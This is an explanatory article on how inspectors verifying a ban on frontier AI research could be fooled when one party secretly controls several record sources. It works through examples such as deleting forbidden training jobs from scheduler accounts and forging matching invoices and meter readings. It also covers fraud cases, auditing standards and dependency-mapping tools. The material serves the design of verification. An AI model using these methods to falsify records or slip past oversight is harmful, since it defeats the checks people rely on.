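# Hidden common control of record sources in inspections of AI laboratories

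## The records inspectors would compare and the ways one party can control them

Hidden common control is a weakness in inspections that work by comparing records. An inspector who wants to know what an AI laboratory did last month could ask for the list of jobs its computers ran, the bill from its cloud provider, the electricity company's meter readings and the payroll. If the four agree, the inspector has a reason to believe them, because a laboratory with something to hide would have had to falsify all four consistently. That reasoning fails if one party can alter all four, since that party can make false records match, and an inspector who does not know about this control will see nothing wrong.

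The problem of hidden common control arises in proposals for international agreements that would forbid some kinds of AI research. A record source is any system or organisation that keeps a record inspectors can compare with other records. The host state is the state where the laboratory and its record keepers operate.

### Why a ban on research would need records

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher starts from a draft treaty meant to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. Limits on chips alone would not do this, because AI also improves through better algorithms and data. The treaty therefore also forbids "restricted research", meaning AI research that either makes AI systems more capable or would undermine the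 verification system. Scher leaves open exactly which research should count as restricted.

Research is harder to see from outside than a data centre. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) provide. He knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to detect. Researchers also benefit from writing down what they tried, so much of the evidence about forbidden research would be in a laboratory's own files.

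Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert project, with good security and secret data centres, that inspectors do not suspect exists. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, known to the inspectors and generally law-abiding, might break the rules. Or a small group of rogue academics might continue forbidden research out of conviction, with few resources and probably slow progress. Comparing records helps mainly with the established company, since inspectors can only request records from an organisation they know about. It is also relevant to states, because a state could hide forbidden work inside a declared laboratory and help to falsify the paperwork.

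One of Scher's 28 candidate mechanisms is "recordkeeping and disclosure on request". High-risk organisations would keep auditable records of important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and hand over selected parts when inspectors ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works partly in this way, since states declare relevant activities and open facility records during inspections. Scher considers this mechanism easier to introduce than stationing auditors full-time inside the laboratory, and probably more palatable, but weaker as evidence. He informally ranks it tenth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. To strengthen it, he suggests that inspectors could compare the records with the laboratory's visible outputs, such as product releases, or that the laboratory could enter its code in a cryptographically signed ledger. Although a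 signed ledger can expose later changes to an entry, it cannot establish that the entry was true when it was written.

### No such inspections take place

No AI inspection regime of this kind is operating, and the news from October to early December 2026 contains no sign of one starting. In the United States, companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The company picks and pays this auditor, whereas an inspector would need the trust of a rival state and would look for forbidden research rather than monitor model safety. President Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under his director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national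 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is developing ways to report incidents but has no regulatory role, and no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The same article says that China's government has wide powers over technology firms, but many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal logs.

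Talks between the US and China concern matters other than inspections. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The talks produced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Outside verification is only a proposal for now, though *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that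 outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development.

### What a laboratory records, and who keeps it

Scher mentions several of the records below but does not go into who keeps each one, which matters as much as their content to the question of control.

- Scheduler accounts. The scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which chips, and its accounts list each job with its user, its start and end times and the chips it used. The laboratory's own engineers usually run it, or the cloud provider does if the laboratory rents a managed cluster.
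- Cloud invoices, which show how much computing the laboratory rented and what it paid. The provider issues them from its own metering, and the laboratory's bank holds a record of the payments.
- Chip telemetry: readings of utilisation, temperature and memory traffic from the chips and the software that manages them. Whoever operates the data centre collects these.
- Power readings. The electricity company reads a meter where the supply enters the site, while the data centre's operator reads separate meters on the rows and racks inside.
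- Badge logs, which show who opened which door and when. The company's security department keeps them, or else the landlord or a security contractor.
- Payroll, which shows who works for the laboratory and since when, though little about what they do. The personnel department keeps it, often through an outside payroll firm, and the tax authority receives part of the same information.
- Code repositories, which hold the saved changes to the laboratory's software, each with an author and a time. The laboratory or a hosting company keeps the main copy and engineers have copies on their own machines. In Git, the usual system, the author's name and the time come from the engineer's computer and are easy to make up.

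One party may keep several of the seven records. A laboratory that owns its data centre may itself run the scheduler, the telemetry, the inside meters, the badge system and the repository, and it will have no cloud invoice for work done there. The only records kept by outsiders would then be the electricity company's meter readings and whatever the payroll firm and the tax authority hold.

The comparison relies on what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspectors check the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 chips, billed by use, for a thirty-day month, or 720,000 chip-hours. It spends 50,000 chip-hours on a forbidden experiment and deletes those jobs from the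 scheduler accounts. The accounts now show idle chips, but the invoice still charges for the hours and the power meter shows a busy cluster. To hide the experiment, someone also has to change the invoice and the meter readings by matching amounts for the same hours.

If the laboratory leaves the jobs in place and only relabels them as permitted work, the invoice and the meter will both be consistent with the false label, because neither records what the work was for. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell types of work apart by their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Small experiments would also be hard to detect, since eight chips running all month would use only 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total in this example. Agreement among these records therefore helps rule out some violations more than others, even when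 every record keeper is honest.

### What independence means

Two sources are independent if, once the facts are fixed, an error or forgery in one makes an error or forgery in the other no more likely. In symbols, with F for the facts and A and B for the events that the first and the second record are false:

P(B | A, F) = P(B | F)

The condition about the facts is easy to overlook. Two people's wristwatches agree all day because both follow the time, but that does not make the watches dependent. They are dependent if, at a given moment such as noon, one watch being five minutes fast makes it more likely that the other is fast too. This would be the case if both owners had set their watches by the same station clock, and the watches' agreement would then reveal little beyond what that clock showed. It would not be the case if each owner had used a different reliable signal.

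Records that differ in name, format and location can still come from the same source. For example, a single metering program may have produced both a database table in one country and a printed invoice in another. Inspectors see such differences first, but these are poor evidence that the records are independent.

Independence is harder to achieve against forgery than against accidental faults, because sources that fail separately by accident can still be falsified together. Two log systems may break down for unrelated reasons, but a manager who falsifies one log to hide an experiment has a strong reason to falsify the other, since a mismatch would expose the forgery. If that manager can alter both logs, a forgery in one makes a forgery in the other much more likely.

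### How one party comes to control several sources

Common control is the power of one party to alter several record sources. It is hidden if the inspectors do not know about it when they rely on the sources' agreement. Common control exists even if the party has never used this power and all the records are true. Even then, the inspectors cannot soundly argue that nobody could have made false records match.

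The most visible way for one party to control several records is to own the organisations that keep them. If a laboratory's parent company also owns the cloud service that the laboratory rents, one board controls both the scheduler accounts and the invoices. A ministry in the host state could order a private electricity company and a private payroll firm to alter their files, without owning either, and forbid both to mention the order. One contractor may hold administrator passwords for both the badge system and the scheduler's database, perhaps without senior managers at either organisation having considered the combination. Two record keepers that share no staff may also buy their software from the same vendor, whose next update could change how both the rack meters and the chip telemetry report their readings.

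In all these cases the party has to alter several records and keep them consistent. With common origin it has to alter only one, because the others are copied or calculated from that record and agree with it whether or not it is true. If a cloud provider computes its invoice from the scheduler's usage table, a false entry in the table will make the invoice false too, even if the people who prepare the invoice are honest.

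In the last form of control, one party controls the channel, the route a record takes from its source to the inspector, but not the source itself. For example, an electricity company may read its meter correctly and send the figures to the laboratory's compliance office, which forwards them to the inspector. Anyone who edits files in that office can change or remove figures before they reach the inspector.

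Records can share an error by accident. If the badge system and the scheduler take the time from one server whose clock is an hour slow, both logs will be an hour out and will still agree. Such an accident would hide a violation only by luck, and it might equally throw suspicion on a laboratory that did nothing wrong. A forger, by contrast, changes exactly the entries that matter, so failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to the risk of forgery. However, a hostile party who gains control of a component that can accidentally introduce errors into several records can use it to do so deliberately.

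### One set of forged papers, many reports

When one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several pieces, intelligence officers call it circular reporting. In a well-documented case that began in 2001, American agencies received reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The Los Angeles Times, in *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, reviewed these seemingly independent reports and concluded that they originated in forged documents that Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy, was trying to sell.

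The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* shows how the reports accumulated. The CIA issued one in October 2001 and two more in February and March 2002, all based on information from a single foreign service, widely reported to be Italy's. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency based its own February report on the CIA's. In November 2002, a French foreign ministry official told the State Department that France also had information about an attempted purchase and believed it was true. By then there were five reports from three bodies in two countries. In March 2003, the US government learned that the French assessment was based on the same forgeries, although France's own spy service had rejected the papers as fake the year before, according to one of its former officials.

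Nobody had to control the CIA, the Pentagon or the French ministry for this to happen. American officials believe that the forger wanted money, and the agencies repeated the story without knowing where it began. One official told the Los Angeles Times that it was "the same bad information coming in different doors". A real event also made the forgery more credible. Analysts noticed that the text of the supposed contract fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999. A forger who builds on true entries gets real agreement with honest records without any extra work.

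The International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the fraud after its staff got the papers themselves in February 2003; further reports had not helped. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's work on Iraq, searched the web for a detail in a letter dated 2000 and found that the letter cited Niger's 1965 constitution, which the country had replaced in 1999. Within about a month the agency had told the United States that the documents were forgeries. The check worked because it used a public fact that neither the forger nor any of the reporting services controlled.

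The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reports that a British inquiry under Lord Butler found that Britain had credible intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraq had sought uranium. Martino later claimed that Italy's spy service had sent his dossier to the British as well. British officials would not show the raw intelligence to the CIA or the atomic energy agency, so neither could check whether the sources were separate. The American-led search after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium after 1991, which counts against the claim but leaves the origin of the British reports unsettled.

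### What inspectors would have to show first

Inspectors at an AI laboratory would be in much the same position as the agencies that received the Niger reports, except that someone might have arranged the agreement among the records to mislead them. They might bring their own instruments, an idea in the earlier work on chip monitoring that Scher cites, including a six-layer proposal by Baker and colleagues. As long as they depend on other people's records, they need to decide what they must show about the sources before they count agreement as evidence, because even a small chance of hidden common control limits how strong that evidence can be, however many records agree.

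There are four main views on what makes record sources independent enough for inspectors to rely on. The first is that separate owners are enough, provided each record reaches the inspectors directly from its keeper. The second is that inspectors should also examine the software, administrators and suppliers that the keepers share. The third is that neither check helps when the host state is itself the suspect, because it can command every record keeper on its territory. The fourth is that inspectors may not need to show full independence, because even when sources partly depend on one another, a forger has to keep each additional record consistent with the rest.

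## The view that separate owners and direct channels are enough

Financial auditors have long faced a version of the inspectors' problem, because a company's managers may want to overstate how much money it has in the bank. Auditors therefore write to the bank instead of relying on the company's own paperwork. The first view of independence applies this practice to AI laboratories. On this view, a record is good evidence if an outside party with no stake in the result keeps it and the inspectors obtain it directly from that party.

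This view has considerable merit. A cloud provider meters its customers' usage in order to get paid, so it would keep the record even without inspections, and it would lose money on an invoice that omitted 50,000 chip-hours. A laboratory can edit its own scheduler accounts without outside help, but to falsify the invoice it would need help from people at another company who gain nothing from the forbidden experiment, and any of them might later talk. The checks also take little effort and are fairly unintrusive. Inspectors can look up a provider's owners and write to its billing department without seeing source code or administrator accounts, which laboratories would be reluctant to show to a foreign inspector.

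### Auditing standards on outside evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2310* covers confirmation, the auditors' term for getting a written answer from an outside party about an item in the accounts. The standard's premise is that evidence from a knowledgeable external source is "generally more reliable" than evidence from inside the company alone.

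Most of the standard is about keeping the company out of the exchange. The auditor should choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. If a bank sends its reply to anyone else, the auditor should ask the bank to send it again directly, and treat the request as unanswered if no direct reply arrives. Auditors who know that an outside party is biased towards the company, or under pressure from it, should take this into account when deciding whom to ask.

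An ordinary request states the balance and asks whether the bank agrees, while a blank form asks the bank to fill in the balance itself. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer recipients reply because answering takes more work. An inspector could similarly ask a cloud provider how many chip-hours it billed a laboratory in March, without mentioning the 670,000 in the laboratory's scheduler accounts. This would prevent a careless clerk from agreeing to the figure without checking, and a dishonest clerk would have to get it from the laboratory before giving a matching answer.

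Many confirmations are now sent through electronic platforms. Before using a platform, the auditor should check whether the company could override its safeguards against tampering, for example through ownership, a business relationship or a contractual right. If it could, the auditor should not use the platform. This is close to a test for common control, but it covers only the platform, not the bank's own systems.

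The PCAOB adopted the standard in September 2023, and it applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the board had brought enforcement cases against auditors who failed to follow the older rules, including some who failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

Auditors often take the shortcut of accepting an outside party's document from the company itself, such as a bank statement that the finance department has saved as a file. The PCAOB's amendments to another standard, AS 1105 on audit evidence, make auditors responsible for evaluating the reliability of external information that the company provides in electronic form (Federal Register, 2024). Auditors can either test whether anyone has modified the information or test the company's controls over receiving, maintaining and processing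 it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*.

The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (WICPA, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, 2025), so for companies that use the calendar year, the 2026 accounts are the first it covers. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024), which represents US audit firms, objected that the board seemed to presume the same risk of modification for all such information. The objection is reasonable for ordinary audits, in which most bank statements are genuine and checking each one costs money. It has less force in an arms control inspection, where the party forwarding the file is the suspect. Inspectors should be wary of the second option for the same reason, since controls over incoming documents constrain a junior employee much more than they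 constrain the managers who designed them.

Under these rules, meter readings that the electricity company sends straight to the inspector would count as a confirmation. If the laboratory's compliance office forwarded the same readings, they would be external information provided by the company (here, the laboratory), and the inspector would have to show that nobody had changed them on the way.

### How Peregrine's owner answered for the bank

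Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, is a good test of the channel because the outside party was a real, separately owned bank. Peregrine's founder and owner, Russell Wasendorf Sr., stole from its customers for nearly twenty years. When the firm collapsed in July 2012, about $215 million was missing. The customers' money was supposed to be in an account at US Bank, which took no part in the forgeries.

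Wasendorf described his method in a signed confession. He had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened and made counterfeits for everyone else. When accountants and regulators began mailing banks forms to confirm balances, he rented a post office box in the bank's name and printed its address on the counterfeit statements, so the forms came to him. He typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back. When regulators began to accept online bank statements, he learned to fake those too.

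The people checking Peregrine apparently followed the main rule by sending the forms and receiving the replies themselves. Their mistake was to take the bank's address from a document the firm had supplied. The PCAOB now lists a reply from an address other than the one on the request as a warning sign, but Wasendorf's replies would have passed that test because he controlled both addresses. The board also expects auditors to make sure that requests are properly addressed, which would have exposed him only if somebody had looked up the bank's address independently.

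In 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, began using an electronic confirmation service that reached banks through contacts it had verified. Peregrine had to authorise the bank to answer. Wasendorf finally signed the authorisation, and on 9 July he attempted suicide and left the confession. Peregrine had been reporting more than $220 million in an account that held about $5 million. A federal judge sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison in 2013.

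US Bank had held the true figure all along, so the checkers could have exposed this fraud without a second bank or a cleverer analysis. This is the best evidence for the view that a direct channel to an honest outsider can be enough. The case also suggests that inspectors should get the electricity company's contact details from a public regulator or the company's head office, and never from a letterhead in the laboratory's files. But the fraud lasted almost two decades under regular confirmations, and inspectors could easily fall into the same routine of posting forms and filing replies without asking where the replies come from.

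### Tracing who owns a record keeper

A direct channel to a record keeper is of little use if the laboratory's owner also owns the record keeper, so inspectors have to find out who controls each one. The share register lists the legal owner, who may be a nominee holding the shares for somebody else. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately profits from the shares or decides what happens to them.

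Control can also be separate from ownership. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes with well under a fifth of the shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Control can rest on the right to appoint directors, as at OpenAI, where the restructuring of October 2025 gave a non-profit foundation about 26% of the company and the power to choose the company's board. It can also rest on contracts alone. Many Chinese internet groups are listed abroad through a holding company that owns no shares in some of the group's operating businesses in China and directs them through agreements with their shareholders.

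Chains of companies make this harder. Suppose that A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and every share carries one vote. A's economic share of C is

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%.

If C distributes $100 million in profit and B passes on what it receives, A gets $36 million, or 36%. But A controls 60% of the votes at C, because B holds those votes and A decides how B casts them through its own 60% of the votes at B. A can therefore choose C's directors, and through them C's managers.

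Now let C be an AI laboratory that rents its chips from a cloud provider, E. A owns 60% of another company, D, and D owns 60% of E. An inspector asks both firms to list everyone with an economic share of 50% or more. C names B, and E names D. The two lists have no name in common, although A can have both the scheduler accounts and the invoices altered. Lowering the threshold to 25% would put A on both lists at 36%, but A could cut its share to 21.6% by adding one more 60% holding to each chain. With six such holdings in a row, A's share is 4.7%, below even a 5% threshold, and A still controls the company at the bottom.

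Inspectors can address this by asking who controls the decisions at each link in the chain, continuing upward until they reach someone nobody else controls. The US Treasury's sanctions office does roughly this when it works out which companies belong to a sanctioned person. If sanctioned person A owns at least half of company B, and B owns at least half of company C, the office treats both companies as A's, without multiplying the percentages. However, its rule covers only ownership, so a company that A controls through extra votes, board appointments or contracts could fall outside it.

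What an ownership statement reveals depends on how the law is drafted. The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to file a statement of their owners from January 2027. A developer that is privately held, or has a privately held parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. The Act does not define "beneficially own", so it is unclear whether C's statement should list A with the 36% it profits from or the 60% it can vote. Under the 50% threshold, A would have to be listed only if its voting share counts.

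The same Act has a much better definition a few pages earlier. An "affiliate" is anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. This would cover A, B, C, D and E. But the legislature used the term to add up the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, which determines whether the developer is large enough for the law's stricter duties. It did not use the term to decide who must appear in the ownership statement.

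### Cloud providers as outside record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the auditor's view in AI governance. It proposes that governments regulate AI developers partly through the companies that rent them computing power. These cloud providers would help secure AI systems and enforce rules. They would also act as record keepers, telling the government who was using large amounts of computing, and as verifiers, checking what customers claimed about their own activities.

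Heim and colleagues argued that providers already had most of the data needed to estimate how much computing a job had used and whether it was training a model or running a finished one, and would not have to read the customer's code or data. This made the proposal attractive. The paper used President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as its case study because the order had begun to set reporting duties for providers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal is now mainly of interest as a design.

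An inspector could use the design much as an auditor uses a bank, by asking the provider for a laboratory's usage and comparing the answer with the laboratory's own accounts. Heim and colleagues were writing about national regulation, though, where the provider answers to its own government. International inspectors would also have to worry that this government might order the provider to alter its records.

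Cloud providers also have more of a stake in their customers than a bank usually has in a depositor. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent it chips. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring and has long supplied it with computing. None of these providers controls the laboratory it supplies, so a search for a common controlling owner would find nothing wrong. An auditor following AS 2310 would still have to consider the investments when deciding how far to trust a provider's answer. A provider that stands to lose billions if inspectors shut a laboratory down has an interest in the inspection's outcome, even though its invoices are separate from the laboratory's records.

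The records fail the test where the laboratory and the cloud belong to the same company. Google DeepMind trains its models in Google's data centres, and Alibaba develops its Qwen models and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. If Google's cloud division confirmed Google DeepMind's usage, the company would only be confirming its own figures. The shared ownership is public in such cases, so inspectors know from the start that these records count as one source. The auditor's view therefore clearly implies that the most detailed records of computing cannot corroborate one another at some of the most important laboratories.

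### Independent auditors in current AI laws

Legislators have begun to require that AI auditors be independent, but they have not applied this requirement to the records the auditors read. Illinois was the first to do so, in an Act that generally follows the AI safety laws of California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out the independent annual audit as the requirement the other two laws lack. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

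The Illinois General Assembly defined the auditor's independence mostly in terms of money. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may pay the auditor only if the payment does not depend on the findings. Read literally, the ban on financial interests would allow a developer to hire an audit firm owned by the same parent company, as long as neither company has a financial interest in the other. A court or regulator might still object, because the Act calls for an "independent audit" that follows generally accepted auditing standards.

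California's legislature defined conflicts of interest more broadly. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a state register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. They must refuse the work if they have a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A shared parent company would very probably count. Auditors may not review systems they helped to build, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. People who worked for the company on the matter in question must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's own rules. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law together with SB 813, a companion law on outside organisations that check AI systems against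 state law.

The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses, in which the companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Those clauses don't define "independent". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single testing method. A company could apparently meet the commitment with an auditor that California would reject.

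None of these rules would give auditors a direct channel like the one that exposed Wasendorf. In Illinois the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer supplies them and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. It may also restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and security, and the auditor's job is to check compliance with a safety law, not to catch forgers. But a developer willing to falsify its files could show the false ones even to a fully independent auditor. California's law helps a little because it requires the audit report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If an inspection treaty copied only the rules on auditors, its inspectors would be honest but would still have no outside evidence.

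### Where the two checks fall short

Together, the two checks would stop a laboratory from editing the electricity company's figures in transit or passing off a declared subsidiary as an outsider. They would also force a dishonest laboratory to recruit accomplices at other firms. Auditors have found customers who confirmed false balances to help the company under audit, but each accomplice raises the risk of exposure.

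Ownership checks depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to correct false information in an ownership statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The large developers covered by the law have revenues above $500 million, counting their affiliates, so a full year of penalties is less than 0.1% of revenue. Other laws against fraud may deter them more. Official registers provide only some of the missing information. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to a federal register. Even a correct statement becomes outdated when the company is sold, and the new owner may not disclose the sale, as the Chinese certificate company WoSign did not after it bought its competitor StartCom.

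A bigger difficulty is that people other than the owners can change a record. A cloud provider that computes its invoices from the scheduler's usage table may have no ownership ties to the laboratory and may send those invoices straight to the inspector. But if the laboratory's engineers have administrator rights over the scheduler and delete 50,000 chip-hours, the provider will bill for the remaining 670,000 in good faith. The provider would pass both checks, because neither requires the inspector to find out how it calculated its figure or who could log in to the system that produced it.

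## The view that shared systems matter more than separate owners

On the second view of independence, inspectors should look beyond who owns the record keepers to the software, machines, administrators and suppliers they share. Two firms with no common owner can rely on the same component, and only a map of components would show this. The view draws on the experience of cloud engineers, who often deal with hidden sharing of this kind because it causes outages. A company that needs to avoid downtime keeps copies of its data with two suppliers, which helps only if the two do not fail together.

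### Two storage providers on one network

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes an application whose operator keeps a copy of all its critical data with each of two storage providers, A and B. Each provider has sites in several places, and each site has its own network connection. But A and B both buy these connections from one network company, C. If C suffers a disaster, makes an administrative mistake or has a dispute with another network, the application can lose both copies at once. The operator does not know about C because the storage providers keep their business arrangements confidential.

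Failures similar to Ford's example have happened, although he called the example contrived and his paper speculative. Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, mentions a storm in Dublin that knocked out a power source and its backup generator. The regional clouds of two competitors, Amazon and Microsoft, were both down for many hours. Zhai also cites Google's estimate that close to 37% of failures in its global storage system were "truly correlated".

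Ford suggested that providers could disclose what they rely on in a dependency graph, a diagram of the components beneath each service. An AND node works only if everything below it works, while an OR node works if anything below it does. The application is an OR node over A and B, because either copy is enough. A and B are AND nodes, because each needs C as well as its own equipment. The graph therefore shows that both copies depend on C. Ford expected providers to be reluctant to publish such a graph, but thought they might show it to a trusted third party similar to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products for safety.

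### How Independence-as-a-Service finds shared components

Ford and three colleagues turned the idea into a working prototype called Independence-as-a-Service. It was meant to find shared components before they caused an outage, whereas most existing tools diagnosed outages afterwards (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*). Zhai's 2015 doctoral dissertation at Yale describes the method in detail.

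The audit first uses three existing programs to collect dependencies from every server. One infers network connections from traffic, another lists processors, disks and other hardware, and the third lists software packages and the libraries they need. The prototype stores all the results in a common format.

From these results the prototype builds a fault graph, starting at the top with the failure of the whole service. Below that are the failures of the individual servers, joined by an AND gate because the service goes down only if all of them fail. Each server fails if its network, its hardware or its software fails, so an OR gate joins those three. The graph continues down to individual disks, switches and libraries. (Ford's nodes describe working services and Zhai's gates describe failures, which is why a backup copy appears under an OR in Ford's graph and under an AND in Zhai's.)

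A risk group is a set of components whose simultaneous failure brings the service down. It is minimal if every member is necessary. Zhai's smallest example has two systems that back each other up. The first needs components A1 and A2, and the second needs A2 and A3. The exact method works from the bottom of the graph to the top. At an OR gate it collects the risk groups of everything below, which gives {A1} and {A2} for the first system and {A2} and {A3} for the second. At an AND gate it joins one group from each side in every possible way:

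{A1, A2}, {A1, A3}, {A2}, {A2, A3}.

It then drops every set that contains a smaller one, leaving {A2} and {A1, A3}. The designer wanted an outage to require two separate failures, but the failure of A2 alone causes one.

Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 fail independently, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that both systems fail is

0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.224.

Someone who did not know that the systems share A2 would multiply their separate failure probabilities, 0.28 and 0.44, and get 0.123, little more than half the true figure.

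The exact method's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so Zhai also offers a sampling method. In each round, the program flips a coin for every basic component to decide whether it has failed, then works out whether the service would go down. If so, it records the failed components as a risk group. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million rounds took 90 minutes and found 92% of the minimal risk groups. The exact method found them all in 1,046 minutes (over 17 hours). In a conference talk on the prototype, Zhai and colleagues reported a time of about 40 hours for the exact method on 30,528 devices.

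Inspectors would probably do better with the exact method. A cloud operator who finds 92% of the risk groups can prevent most of the outages they would cause, but a forger needs only one risk group and could look for one that the inspectors had missed. Forty hours is also a short time to spend preparing an inspection, and the systems behind a handful of records should have far fewer than 30,528 components.

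Two of Zhai's case studies show how easily people create shared dependencies by accident. In the first, an operator wants to run a service on two racks of a data centre whose layout Zhai took from a real one. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs of racks had no unexpected risk group, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking one of these. In the second, Zhai ran a storage service on two virtual machines in a four-server cloud. The audit showed that the cloud's placement software had put both on the same physical server. The software chooses at random among the least busy servers, regardless of which machines are meant to back each other up.

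### Comparing component lists in secret

Competing cloud providers do not want to show each other their component lists, so the prototype includes a way to count the components that several lists share without revealing which ones they are.

Each provider first gives its components standard names, such as a router's internet address or a software package's name and version number. It encrypts every name with its own key, shuffles the list and passes it to the next provider, which encrypts and shuffles it again. The encryption is commutative, meaning that the order in which the providers use their keys doesn't affect the result. Once every list has been through every provider, a component that was on two lists appears as the same string of characters on both. The providers can then count the matches without being able to read the component names.

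The score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of components on every list divided by the number of different components across all the lists. Zhai and colleagues illustrated it with three clouds. Cloud A uses one internet provider and two power sources. Cloud B uses the same two power sources but a different internet provider. Cloud C uses B's internet provider and has its own power source. A and B share two of their four components, so their similarity is 0.5. B and C share one of four, so their similarity is 0.25. A and C share none, which makes them the best pair.

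In a third case study, Zhai compared four storage programs from different developers. Similarity between pairs ranged from 0.14 for MongoDB and CouchDB to 0.51 for Riak and MongoDB, so separately developed products can have half of their software packages in common. The method is also quick, taking a provider about 200 seconds of computing when three providers each listed 100,000 components.

A similarity score is less useful against forgery than against outages. Suppose two record keepers have 1,000 components each and share only one, a group of administrators who can change both records. Their similarity is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005, so they would look almost perfectly independent. The inspectors would need to know which component the two share and what it can do, but the encryption is designed to hide that. Comparing standard names can also miss a shared vendor. If one vendor supplies version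 3.1 of a program to one record keeper and version 3.2 to the other, the names will not match, although the vendor could tamper with both.

### What would have to change for a suspect who may lie

The private comparison relies on honest inputs. Zhai assumes that the providers do not collude and are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure but may try to learn more than they should from what they receive. He recognises that a provider could leave components off its list to look more independent, and suggests two safeguards. Security chips could prove remotely that the provider had followed the procedure. Alternatively, providers could sign and keep the data they entered, so that an authority with powers like those of the American tax service could check some of it later.

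The later checks look more useful for inspections. A security chip can prove that the right program ran, but that program will still give a wrong answer if its list is incomplete. An authority that examines the systems themselves may find what the list left out. However, a laboratory hiding forbidden research has a much stronger reason to lie than a cloud provider hoping for a better ranking, and it might need to omit only one item, such as a shared administrator account.

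Inspectors would also need a different graph, one that shows who can change a record, whereas an outage graph shows what each service needs in order to run. Ford's network company can cut off both storage providers, but it cannot alter their data unnoticed if the data are digitally signed. An administrator who has the password to a billing database may go on leave for a month without affecting the service, so an outage graph would not need to include her. A program that infers connections from network traffic will also miss her if she doesn't log in during the monitoring period. Inspectors would have to find people like her in account lists, password stores and support contracts.

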